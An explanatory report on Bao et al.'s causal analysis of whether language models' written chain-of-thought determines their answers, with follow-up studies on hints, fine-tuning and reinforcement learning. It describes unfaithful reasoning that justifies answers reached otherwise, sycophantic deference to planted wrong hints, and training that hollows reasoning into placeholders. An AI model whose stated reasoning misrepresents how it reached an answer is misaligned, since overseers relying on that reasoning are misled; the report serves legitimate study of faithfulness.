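# Does a Language Model's Written Reasoning Cause Its Answer? The Causal Analysis of Bao et al. (2024)

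## What did Bao and colleagues ask, and how did they test it?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. A user can ask the model for an answer directly or ask it to work through the problem first, with a prompt such as "Let's think step by step". The reasoning steps that the model then writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. Jason Wei and colleagues described the technique in 2022, and it soon became a common way to get better results on mathematics and logic problems. The steps also look like an explanation of the answer, so someone who sees an addition worked out digit by digit will naturally assume that the model used those steps to get the total.

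Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found reason to doubt that assumption in *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners*. They graded the steps and the answers separately. On sums of two six-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reached the right total after wrong steps in 64.8% of cases, and the stronger GPT-4 did so in 74.4%. On multiplication, GPT-3.5 wrote correct steps and then a wrong product in 44.0% of cases. They later called both kinds of mismatch consistency errors.

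Two of their examples illustrate these errors. When asked for 858 × 624, GPT-4 correctly worked out the partial products 3,432, 17,160 and 514,800, but added them up to 533,392 instead of 535,392. In a logic puzzle about a character called Charlie, GPT-4 applied the rule that anyone nice and rough is kind, without having established that Charlie was rough. It still correctly concluded that Charlie is furry.

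Mismatches like these suggest that the answer may not have come from the written steps, but they don't prove it. The many cases in which the steps and answer agree don't settle the question either. If both came from a common source, such as a tentative answer the model reached while processing the prompt, good steps and good answers would usually appear together even if the steps had no effect on the answer. Testing whether the steps matter requires changing them and seeing what happens to the answer. Bao and colleagues did this with both the steps and the instructions.

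The study exists in two versions. The preprint, from February 2024, had the title about "non-causal reasoners". Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented the final version, *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, at COLING, the International Conference on Computational Linguistics, in January 2025. Between the two versions, they changed how they reworded instructions and revised their conclusion about worked examples in the prompt. They also renumbered their categories, so type II in the preprint is type III in the final version, and vice versa. A follow-up from the same group, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), uses the final numbering, as does the rest of this report.

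### Three variables and two effects

Bao and colleagues divide each exchange with a model into three parts and treat each as a variable. The instruction, Z, includes the task description, the role the prompt assigns to the model, any worked examples and the phrasing around the question. The question itself stays the same throughout. The chain of thought, X, is the reasoning steps the model writes, and the answer, Y, is what comes after them.

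Bao and colleagues use notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to describe interventions, which are deliberate replacements of one part. P(Y | X) is the distribution of answers when the steps happen to be X. P(Y | do(X)) is the distribution of answers when an experimenter sets the steps to X, regardless of what the model would have written. Only the second expression separates the influence of the steps from the influence of whatever produced them.

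Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the average of Y, written E(Y), is simply accuracy. The average treatment effect is the change in accuracy that an intervention brings about. For the steps, with the instruction held fixed, it is

E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

and for the instruction, with the steps held fixed, it is

E(Y | X, do(Z)) − E(Y | X).

In each case, the null hypothesis is that the effect is zero. If Bao and colleagues reject it, they draw an arrow from the part they changed to the answer.

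### Four possible structures

A structural causal model is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Two arrows can point to the answer, and each can be present or absent, so there are four possible diagrams. Bao and colleagues associate each diagram with a behaviour.

| Type | Do the steps affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? | Behaviour |
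|---|---|---|---|
| I, causal chain | yes | no | reasoning |
| II, common cause | no | yes | explaining |
| III, full connection | yes | yes | a mixture of reasoning and explaining |
| IV, isolation | no | no | neither |

In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the steps and the steps shape the answer, so rewording the instruction doesn't change the answer if the steps stay the same. In the common-cause structure, the instruction influences the steps and the answer separately. The steps then resemble a justification for a belief the model holds regardless of them, which is why Bao et al. call this explaining. Such steps are unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect what produced the answer.

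The architecture of these models would suggest full connection, since every token can draw on everything to its left, including the instruction and the steps. But a model may not use all of its context on every task, so the experiment tests which arrows appear in practice. Isolation means that neither intervention had a measurable effect, so the answer seems to depend on the question alone. Fu and colleagues compare this to having memorised the answer.

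Bao and colleagues tested only the arrows that end at the answer. They assumed the arrow from instruction to steps, which appears in types I to III. This assumption is safe, since a model asked to reason step by step usually does.

The causal chain also serves as the picture of human reasoning that the final title refers to. Bao and colleagues did not test any people. They took from psychology the idea that causal links are basic to human thought, citing a 2015 review by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado among other work, and used it to set up the chain as the ideal. This premise is debatable as a description of how people reason. Someone who sees at a glance that a sum comes to 1,000 and then writes out the working for a teacher would count as type II. The study can show how far a model departs from the ideal chain, but it has no data on how often people do.

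### What the authors changed

In each experiment the model received an instruction together with a set of steps, and had only to supply the answer. Two of the interventions replaced the steps:

- Golden reasoning is the correct solution that comes with the dataset. The authors put it in place of the model's own steps. FOLIO and LogiQA, two of the logic tasks, have no results for this intervention.
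- Corrupted reasoning ("random CoT" in the paper) is the model's own steps with damage. In mathematics problems the authors swapped digits at random. In logic problems they turned the last third of the statements into their negations, having settled on this after trying other kinds of damage.

The other two changed the instruction and left the steps alone. By default, the prompt told the model to act as a math teacher. For the preprint, Bao and colleagues only replaced the teacher with a detective, a chef or a judge. For the final version, they had GPT-4 rewrite the whole instruction around a new role. The chef, for instance, had to treat the problem like a recipe in a busy kitchen. This changes the wording much more, but the task stays the same.

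The second alteration was a planted hint. Bao and colleagues inserted a sentence that began "I think the correct answer is" and ended with a wrong answer, either the true number with one digit replaced or one of the wrong options. They ran both alterations twice, once with the model's own steps in place and once with golden reasoning. With the two replacements of the steps, this makes six experiments per model and task where golden reasoning was available.

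The published tables of the final version show that Bao and colleagues turn these results into a label by drawing an arrow wherever at least one effect is significant. This makes an arrow from the instruction somewhat more likely than one from the steps, because there are four tests of the instruction and two of the steps (for FOLIO and LogiQA, two and one).

### Tasks and models

Three tasks came from mathematics and three from logic. For arithmetic, Bao and colleagues generated 500 problems at each of two levels of difficulty, using six- and nine-digit numbers for addition and two- and three-digit numbers for multiplication. The causal tests use six-digit addition and three-digit multiplication. They also drew 500 problems at random from GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems.

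Each ProofWriter problem describes a small invented world, such as the one about Charlie, and gives facts and rules from which the model must judge a statement true, false or unknown. Bao and colleagues used 600 of these problems, each taking five steps of inference. They also used all 204 problems in the development set of FOLIO, which experts wrote to be closer to real-world situations, and 600 problems from LogiQA, which draws on verbal-reasoning exams.

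Bao and colleagues mainly compared four chat models: the June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They tested each model on six tasks, and only four of the 24 model-task pairs turned out to be causal chains. They used three variants of Mistral-7B for a separate comparison of training methods. All these models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are of historical interest.

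### When is a change in accuracy more than chance?

Because the same questions appear before and after each intervention, the authors could compare the answers pair by pair. They used McNemar's test, which ignores every question whose outcome stayed the same and looks only at those that flipped. Let b be the number of answers that went from wrong to right and c the number that went from right to wrong. If the intervention did nothing, a flip should be as likely in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

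(b − c)² / (b + c)

and the larger it is, the harder it is to put the imbalance down to luck. The authors called an effect significant at p < 0.01, meaning that luck alone would produce an imbalance at least this large less than once in a hundred times. For this statistic the threshold lies at about 6.63.

On GSM8K, for example, GPT-3.5 answered 371 of 500 questions correctly with its own steps (an accuracy of 0.742) and all 500 with golden reasoning (1.000). All 129 wrong answers became right and no right answer became wrong, so b = 129 and c = 0. The statistic is 129² / 129 = 129, about twenty times the threshold. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all 129 going the same way would be around 10⁻³⁹.

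The test scores answers only as right or wrong, so it can miss the influence of corrupted reasoning steps. If those steps lead a model from one wrong answer to another, they have influenced the answer, but the test detects no change.

### Two labels worked out in full

The preprint gives complete results for GPT-3.5, which the table below converts into accuracies for word problems and six-digit addition. An asterisk marks a significant change from the first row or, in the last two rows, from the golden-reasoning row.

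| Steps | Instruction | GSM8K | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's own | original | 0.742 | 0.782 |
| golden | original | 1.000* | 0.768 |
| corrupted | original | 0.018* | 0.764 |
| model's own | new role | 0.742 | 0.656* |
| model's own | wrong hint | 0.746 | 0.228* |
| golden | new role | 1.000 | 0.626* |
| golden | wrong hint | 1.000 | 0.198* |

On GSM8K, the answer depended on the reasoning steps. With golden reasoning, every answer was correct. When Bao and colleagues scrambled the digits in the steps, only 9 of 500 answers were correct, down from 371. The preprint doesn't list which answers changed, but any pattern of changes that produces this drop gives a test statistic of at least 344. Changing the instruction had almost no effect. The new role left accuracy unchanged, the wrong hint was followed by two more correct answers than before, and neither made a difference when golden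 reasoning was in place. The causal graph therefore has an arrow to the answer from the steps but none from the instruction, which makes it a causal chain (type I).

Addition showed nearly the opposite pattern. The model got 7 fewer answers right out of 500 when its steps were replaced with perfect ones, and 9 fewer when they were corrupted. Neither drop was significant. (If nine answers had changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the drop would have been significant, with a probability of about 0.004, so at least one answer must have changed from wrong to right when its steps were corrupted.) A false hint lowered accuracy from 0.782 to 0.228, which is 277 fewer right answers. The hint lowered accuracy slightly more, to 0.198, when the prompt also contained a flawless worked solution. Addition is therefore a common-cause case (type II), with an arrow to the answer from the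 instruction but none from the steps.

Telling the model to be a detective, chef or judge, with no planted answer, was enough to lose 63 right answers, a significant effect. This label therefore stands even if one objects that a planted answer is more than wording, and that a model deferring to the user's stated opinion isn't responding to how the task is phrased. The fuller rewordings in the final version had a stronger effect on addition, where the four instruction changes move accuracy by 0.408 on average, compared with 0.348 in the preprint. On GSM8K the average is 0.001.

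Raw effects are hard to compare when starting accuracies differ, because a model can't lose more accuracy than it has. Fu and colleagues therefore divide the effect by the largest one possible, which for a harmful intervention is the starting accuracy, and call the result the relative average treatment effect (R-ATE). Corrupted steps had an R-ATE of 98% on GSM8K (0.724 out of 0.742) and 2% on addition (0.018 out of 0.782). The wrong hint had an R-ATE of 71% on addition.

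GPT-3.5 relied on its written steps for the word problems in GSM8K but ignored them in addition, where it didn't need them. It got 96.2% of the six-digit sums right when asked for the total straight away, but only 67.4% when it wrote the steps and the answer in one go. On GSM8K, the steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 74.8%. Bao and colleagues suggest that the text such models train on mostly states sums outright and seldom works through them digit by digit, except in school textbooks. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results, since the model could add reliably without written steps but couldn't solve word problems reliably without them.

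## How often did the written steps determine the answer?

Changing the written steps significantly changed a model's accuracy in 14 of the 24 pairings of model and task. The table shows the label Bao and colleagues gave each pairing.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | II, common cause | III, full connection | II, common cause | II, common cause |
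| Multiplication | IV, isolation | III, full connection | III, full connection | I, causal chain |
| GSM8K | III, full connection | III, full connection | I, causal chain | I, causal chain |
| ProofWriter | III, full connection | III, full connection | III, full connection | III, full connection |
| FOLIO | II, common cause | IV, isolation | I, causal chain | IV, isolation |
| LogiQA | II, common cause | IV, isolation | III, full connection | IV, isolation |

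The 24 pairings comprise four causal chains, five common-cause cases, ten full connections and five cases of isolation. These results suggest that written steps often don't determine the answer. The preprint's phrase "non-causal reasoners" overstates them, since the steps affected the answer in 14 pairings. In 10 of those 14, the instruction affected it as well.

Of the ten pairings without an effect, six come from FOLIO and LogiQA, where Bao et al. ran only one test of the steps. Three are on addition, and the last is Llama 2 7B on multiplication, which it almost always got wrong. On GSM8K and ProofWriter, the steps affected the answers of all four models.

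As with GPT-3.5 on addition and word problems, much of this pattern seems to depend on whether a model needed the steps. Writing out steps significantly raised accuracy over answering directly in seven pairings: all four models on GSM8K, both OpenAI models on ProofWriter, and GPT-4 on multiplication. Changing the steps had a significant effect in all seven of these pairings, but in only seven of the other 17. Still, a model can evidently follow steps that don't help it. For example, GPT-3.5 multiplied three-digit numbers more accurately without steps (54.2% correct) than with them (45.0%), yet corrupting the steps reduced its accuracy to zero.

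### Did larger and more accurate models rely on their steps more?

When both models wrote out their steps, GPT-4 averaged 80.7% accuracy over the six tasks and GPT-3.5 averaged 57.2%. But both had a causal chain on the same number of tasks, two. The steps affected GPT-4's answers on only three tasks, compared with five for GPT-3.5, and the instruction affected them on two, compared with four.

In the preprint, Bao and colleagues described a "ladder" of causal structures that larger models tend to move up. In the abstract of the final version, they concluded instead that making a model larger does not by itself strengthen the causal structure. Comparing the OpenAI models can't settle this, because the company hasn't disclosed their sizes and they differ in other ways too. The two Llama 2 models make a better comparison. The written steps affected the larger model's answers on four tasks and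 the smaller model's on two, but neither had a causal chain.

Newer experiments suggest that the effect of size depends on the task. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models on a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes. The model reads a list of swaps and writes down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models (0.6 billion parameters) gave the answer that followed from the false arrangement in 16–18% of cases, and the largest (14 billion) did so in 97–100%.

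Skill explains part of this trend, because a model that can't keep track of swaps can't carry an error through them either. Across the 25 models, how often a model followed the false arrangement correlated almost perfectly with how accurate its written steps were (r = 0.99). But among the more capable models, the trend with size remained when Xin counted only problems on which the model had written correct steps up to that point. The models also had little chance of solving the puzzle without written steps, since with four or more swaps even the capable ones did no better than chance when they had to answer without them.

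On questions that a model can answer from memory, however, the written steps appear to matter less in larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer while it was still writing its reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes were more accurate at the start of the reasoning for larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the model wrote.

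An answer that a probe can predict early could still change later, so this isn't direct evidence that the steps had no effect. But it fits GPT-4's results in the 2024 study. GPT-4 got 99.6% of additions right without steps, and changing the steps made no significant difference. It got only 48.8% of multiplications right without steps, and its multiplication answers depended heavily on the steps.

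### Consistency errors

Bao and colleagues counted consistency errors (mismatches between steps and answer) for the two OpenAI models on all six tasks.

| Task | GPT-3.5: type | GPT-3.5: errors | GPT-4: type | GPT-4: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (six digits) | II | 64.8% | II | 74.4% |
| Multiplication (three digits) | III | 44.4% | I | 17.8% |
| GSM8K | I | 0% | I | 0% |
| ProofWriter | III | 28.0% | III | 6.0% |
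| FOLIO | I | 12.5% | IV | 7.0% |
| LogiQA | III | 12.5% | IV | 1.0% |

On the addition problems, every mismatch between steps and answer was a correct total after incorrect steps. Both models could add reliably without writing steps, and the steps they did write usually contained mistakes. Every step was correct in only 2.6% of GPT-3.5's worked additions and 25.4% of GPT-4's, although 99.8% of GPT-4's totals were right.

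In one published example, GPT-3.5 had to add 625,126 and 542,611. In the hundreds column it added 5 and 6 instead of 1 and 6, and it kept picking wrong digits until it had an 8 in the hundred-thousands place and a 6 in the millions. Those columns give a total of about 6.8 million, but GPT-3.5 answered 1,163,737, one digit away from the correct 1,167,737. It can't have read that answer off its own columns. Because the steps and the answer are both wrong, this case doesn't count as a consistency error, so the rates in the table miss some of the mismatches between steps and answers.

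The rates also depend on how strictly the steps are graded. For arithmetic, Bao et al. had GPT-3.5 convert the steps into equations, which they compared with the standard solution. They checked 50 conversions per task by hand and found them accurate. For the other four tasks, two of the authors graded 200 randomly chosen solutions per task by hand, and they agreed on 96% of the 100 that both read. They marked steps as wrong if these contained a fallacy or a factual error, or if they failed to reach the correct answer when that was possible. That last rule makes it almost impossible for right steps to precede a wrong answer. The rate of such cases on these four tasks is 0%, except for 1% on LogiQA with GPT-3.5. Bao et al. attribute this to how simple the final step is in these tasks, but the grading rule would produce much the same result.

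The 2024 study found no consistency errors on GSM8K, but a stricter standard can give a very different result. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same collection and reports flawed reasoning behind 44–63% of their right answers. It counts reasoning as flawed when it scores below 0.8 on a scale of reasoning quality. The two studies also tested different models, but the stricter grading probably explains part of such a wide gap.

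Newer models still sometimes reach the right answer after bad steps. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check each step of 437 solutions to questions about supplied texts. Of the solutions with at least one step that the text didn't support, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The researchers had picked solutions on which automatic graders disagreed, so this percentage doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

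Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, investigated where such answers come from, using competition problems that a small Qwen3 model answered correctly by unsound reasoning. In some of these solutions, the correct result appeared suddenly, without a valid derivation. When the researchers made the model answer without writing any steps, its top 64 candidates included the right answer for 83% of the problems with a sudden jump and 63% of the others. Allowing 64 candidates makes this a lenient test, but the difference supports the idea that the model had some access to the answer apart from its written reasoning.

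Mang and colleagues also tested leading 2025 models on 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved by faulty reasoning. They found that GPT-5 used faulty reasoning for 4 of its 29 correct answers, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini for 12 of its 25.

### Do the causal types predict these errors?

Bao and colleagues expect fewer consistency errors in a causal chain than in the other types, because its answer follows from its steps. The 12 pairings with error counts only partly support this. The two common-cause cases have the highest rates, but both are addition, so the task could be responsible. GPT-4's consistency error rate is 17.8% on multiplication, a causal chain, but 6.0% on ProofWriter, a full connection. The rates are also low, at 7.0% and 1.0%, in the two cases of isolation, where the steps supposedly play no part.

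In nearly all of GPT-4's multiplication errors, the steps were correct but the final product was wrong. The model was clearly using the steps, since corrupting them cut its accuracy from 85.8% to 4.0%, but it sometimes added the partial products incorrectly. On LogiQA, the steps and the answer were both right in 62% of cases and both wrong in 37%, so they rarely mismatched, even though corrupting the steps hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy. A model that is good at a task, or consistently misreads a question, can produce matching steps and answers without deriving one from the other.

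### How firm are the labels?

Fu and colleagues treat the types as statistical. They write that every language model is fully connected to some extent, and that its real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining. A missing arrow means only that the tests didn't detect an effect, and they were much better able to detect one in some pairings than in others.

Whether an effect counts as causal depends partly on sample size. With GPT-3.5, a wrong hint lowered accuracy by 0.017 on ProofWriter and by 0.025 on FOLIO. Only the smaller effect counts as causal, because ProofWriter had 600 problems and FOLIO had 204. The drops amount to about ten answers on ProofWriter and about five on FOLIO. A net loss of five answers can't pass McNemar's test at the paper's significance level. Even if only five answers changed, all in the same direction, the statistic would be 5, below the threshold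 of 6.63. If the FOLIO effect had passed, FOLIO would have been a full connection, and GPT-3.5 would have had one causal chain instead of two.

The same problem affects the results for the steps. Corrupting the steps lowered accuracy on FOLIO by 0.049 for GPT-4 and 0.044 for Llama 2 70B, but neither drop was significant, and both pairings count as isolation. On ProofWriter, a smaller drop of 0.025 was significant for Llama 2 70B.

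Very low accuracy causes a different problem. Llama 2 7B got 1 of 500 multiplications right, so corrupted steps or a wrong hint could lower its score by at most one. Golden reasoning could have raised its score, but the model got only six right even when given the correct steps. Its isolation label is therefore weak evidence of where its answers come from, and the comparison with memorised answers makes no sense when almost all of its answers are wrong.

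The choice of interventions matters even more. In a 2025 follow-up, Fu and colleagues dropped the golden reasoning and the reworded instructions. They kept the corrupted steps and the wrong hint, which should both lower accuracy, and treated any increase in accuracy as zero effect. Seven of the 24 pairings changed type, and in each case the earlier label had relied on an effect the new procedure left out.

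| Pairing | First study | Follow-up | Significant effects left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | I | IV | golden reasoning, +0.052 |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | III | I | hint with golden reasoning, −0.060 |
| Llama 2 70B, addition | III | I | golden reasoning, −0.126; hint with golden reasoning, −0.304 |
| Llama 2 70B, multiplication | III | IV | golden reasoning, +0.180; new role and hint with golden reasoning, −0.096 and −0.052 |
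| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | III | IV | golden reasoning, +0.356; new role and hint with golden reasoning, −0.048 and −0.224 |
| Llama 2 70B, ProofWriter | III | I | golden reasoning, +0.092; hint with golden reasoning, −0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, ProofWriter | III | II | golden reasoning, +0.138 |

GPT-4's accuracies after each remaining intervention are the same in both papers, so its two new labels don't come from new runs. On GSM8K, its label changed from the ideal type to isolation. Golden reasoning had raised its accuracy from 94.8% to 100%, while corrupted steps lowered it only to 93.2%, which wasn't a significant change. Memorised answers can't explain why the drop was so small, because GPT-4 got just 49.6% of these problems right when it answered directly. It may have detected the altered digits and redone the calculation, or the undamaged words may still have indicated which operations to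 perform. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but the label "isolation" is misleading in either case.

Llama 2 70B's new label for addition, causal chain, is also odd because this type is supposedly the ideal, yet the first study found that correct steps made the model's answers worse.

An eighth label depends on whether one effect is marked as significant. For GPT-3.5 on multiplication, the hint lowered accuracy by 0.042 when the model's own steps were in place. Bao and colleagues didn't mark this effect as significant, but Fu and colleagues did. Without that mark, the pairing would have moved from full connection to causal chain. As published, the follow-up has six causal chains among the 24 pairings, up from four, and the steps had no significant effect in 14 pairings, up from 10.

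## Do examples or further training strengthen the link?

Bao and colleagues changed their answer between the preprint and the final version. In the preprint, they studied three common techniques: worked examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning (SFT, further training on example responses), and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer). They concluded that all three changed how much the instruction affected the answer but had no significant effect on the link from the steps to the answer. In the final version, they concluded that examples strengthen the causal structure, while SFT and RLHF weaken it.

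Between the preprint and the final version, the reporting changed more than the experiments. For these comparisons, the preprint's tables show only whether each effect was significant, and the significance marks for the reasoning steps barely differ between conditions. The final version adds effect sizes, which differ more, but Bao et al. didn't test whether those differences were larger than chance would produce.

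### Worked examples in the prompt

Bao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 zero, two, four or eight randomly chosen worked examples and repeated the interventions on all six tasks. The effects below are average changes in accuracy, ignoring whether accuracy rose or fell.

| Examples | Effect of steps | Effect of instruction | Accuracy | Causal chains (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.208 | 0.122 | 57.2% | 2 |
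| 2 | 0.251 | 0.059 | 59.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.049 | 58.0% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.229 | 0.065 | 59.2% | 2 |

These averages fit the revised conclusion, but the number of causal chains doesn't rise, and the fall in the instruction's effect comes entirely from addition. On the other five tasks, that effect rises slightly, from an average of 0.037 without examples to between 0.044 and 0.064 with them.

On addition, examples stopped GPT-3.5 from following wrong hints. Without examples, wrong hints made the model lose 277 of its 391 right answers. With two examples it lost 56 of 319, and with four or eight it lost none. But the model didn't start relying on its written steps instead. When given golden reasoning, it got 76.8% of the sums right without examples, 51.0% with two and 37.0% with four.

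With two examples, replacing the model's own steps with correct ("golden") reasoning lowered its accuracy on addition by 12.8 percentage points, to 51.0%, while replacing them with steps containing scrambled digits raised it by 6.2 points, to 70.0%. Both changes are significant, and both count towards a stronger link because the averages ignore direction. Changing the steps did affect the answers, but the model wasn't working out its totals from them, since it did better after scrambled digits than after correct ones.

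The clearest gains were on ProofWriter and FOLIO, where the effect of the steps rose by between 0.076 and 0.172. The effect of the instruction also rose on both tasks, and FOLIO changed from a causal chain to a full connection.

When Fu and colleagues rescored these results, they counted only drops in accuracy, as a share of the largest drop possible (the R-ATE). By that measure, the effect of the steps rose from 40.3% without examples to between 47.3% and 50.0% with them. The number of causal chains was 2, 3, 2 and 3 for zero, two, four and eight examples. The extra chain in each condition with examples is multiplication, where a wrong hint had significantly raised accuracy, which the R-ATE does not count as an effect.

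### SFT and preference training

Bao and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B model with a version trained with SFT and a version trained with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The study used DPO as a substitute for RLHF, so its conclusion about RLHF is based on a single DPO model. All three versions received four worked examples, because the base model couldn't follow instructions without them.

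| Version | Steps: raw effect | Steps: relative effect | Instruction: raw effect | Instruction: relative effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.204 | 39.9% | 0.111 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| SFT | 0.179 | 32.4% | 0.156 | 39.4% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 0.138 | 30.1% | 0.066 | 19.7% | 27.5% |

Judging by the raw effects, SFT made the steps matter less and the instruction matter more, and DPO then weakened both effects. But accuracy also fell, and lower accuracy limits how large an effect can be. On multiplication, the base model solved 17.6% of problems with its own steps and none with corrupted steps, an effect of 0.176. The DPO model solved only 1.0% with its own steps, so its effect couldn't have exceeded 0.010 however much it relied on them.

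The relative effects (R-ATEs) from Fu and colleagues correct for this. On GSM8K, corrupted steps lowered accuracy by 0.426 for the base model and 0.312 for the DPO model, but the R-ATEs were 98% and 96%, so both models depended almost completely on their steps.

After this correction, the steps lose little further influence under DPO. Most of the decline under SFT comes from ProofWriter, where the R-ATE of corrupted steps dropped from 32.0% to zero. The SFT model was still using its steps on ProofWriter, since golden reasoning, which the relative figures leave out, raised its accuracy by 0.378, compared with 0.345 for the base model.

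The relative measure, R-ATE, is unreliable when accuracy is close to zero, because a few answers can decide the result. On addition, the base model got one of 500 sums right and got that one wrong after a wrong hint, which gives an R-ATE of 100%. The SFT model lost all 15 of its right answers, which also gives 100%. The DPO model had no right answers, and the table lists its R-ATE as 0%. That 0% accounts for most of the apparent halving of the instruction's effect under DPO. Without addition, the average R-ATE is 24.3% for the base model, 27.3% for SFT and 23.7% for DPO.

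The evidence that SFT and RLHF weaken the link is therefore limited, and results from another model family suggest the opposite. Fu and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B before and after instruction tuning. Averaged over six tasks, the R-ATE of corrupted steps rose from 41.2% in the base model to 61.2% in the tuned one, while the R-ATE of a wrong hint fell from 56.0% to 7.5%.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

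Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they present a solution. Developers train them mainly through distillation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Distillation is SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model. In RLVR, the model attempts problems and receives a reward when its final answer passes an automatic check.

Fu and colleagues tested five reasoning models from 2025 and five ordinary models on six tasks each. The ordinary models had a causal chain in 30% of cases, and the three distilled reasoning models had one in 50%. The other two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, each had a causal chain on five of the six tasks (83%). Alibaba trained QwQ-32B mainly with RLVR, while DeepSeek-R1 combines RLVR with distillation.

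These models differ in much more than their training method, so the best comparison is among three built on Qwen2.5-32B. The instruction-tuned and distilled versions each had three causal chains, and QwQ-32B had five. Distillation raised average accuracy from 76% to 84% without adding a causal chain.

DeepSeek-R1's causal chains show that its answer depends on its written solution. For reasoning models, the researchers corrupted the thinking and the solution separately, and counted an effect from either one as an effect of the steps. Corrupting DeepSeek-R1's thinking made no significant difference on any task. On multiplication, for example, its accuracy was 99.0% normally, 98.8% with corrupted thinking and 65.2% with a corrupted solution. The researchers didn't test how much the solution depends on the thinking.

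To isolate the effect of RLVR, Fu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on math problems for 2,000 steps. The table gives each intervention's R-ATE before and after this training. MATH500 is a set of 500 math problems.

| Task | Corrupted steps | Wrong hint | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% | III → III |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% | III → III |
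| MATH500 | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% | III → I |
| ProofWriter | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% | III → I |
| FOLIO | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% | I → I |
| LogiQA | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% | III → I |
| Average | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% | |

The number of causal chains rose from one to four because the model stopped responding significantly to the hint on the three tasks that changed type. The effect of the steps fell on two of those tasks and barely changed on the third. LogiQA's new label depends on a drop in the hint's effect from 3.1% to 1.9%. On the two arithmetic tasks, the model became more susceptible to hints.

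RLVR increased the steps' effect on the answer more when the same researchers started from the untuned base model. The average R-ATE of corrupted steps rose from 41.2% to 64.9%, largely because the figure for addition rose from 5.1% to 97.8%. The final average is close to the instruction-tuned model's starting average, so RLVR may strengthen the link mainly when it is weak to begin with.

Fu and colleagues attribute the gain in causal chains to the model learning to ignore irrelevant details. They tested this by adding useless information to MATH500 problems, such as values for *a* and *b* in a problem that contains neither. With these additions, the instruction-tuned model lost 39% of its accuracy before RLVR and about 17% after. Across both training runs, the accuracy loss tended to shrink as causal chains became more common (r = −0.68), but with so few checkpoints the correlation wasn't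 significant (p = 0.065). In a separate comparison using the same training data, distillation produced higher accuracy than RLVR on the original problems but lower accuracy on those with useless information.

### When RLVR makes the steps less important

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, came to a less favourable conclusion about RLVR. Instead of corrupting the steps, they cut them off early and made the model answer immediately. Suppose the full reasoning has T tokens. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

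CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(Bernoulli(pₖ) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T)), summed from k = 1 to T.

Bernoulli(p) is the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome in which "yes" has probability p. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. CIR is zero if a model gives its answer a 90% probability from the first token to the last, and high if the answer becomes likely only near the end of the reasoning.

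The researchers applied RLVR to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Some reasoning became almost empty. On the number puzzle futoshiki, for example, a Llama model of similar size ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where CIR had ended low and a second model couldn't reliably recover the answer from the reasoning alone, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't push a model to use its reasoning steps when the model can learn the task without them.

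### How far do the two studies disagree?

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. CIR doesn't involve a misleading hint, so it can't detect the improvement that produced the extra causal chains in the 2025 study. Both groups measured how much the reasoning steps affect the answer, and Fu and colleagues also found a small average decline in this effect when they trained the instruction-tuned model.

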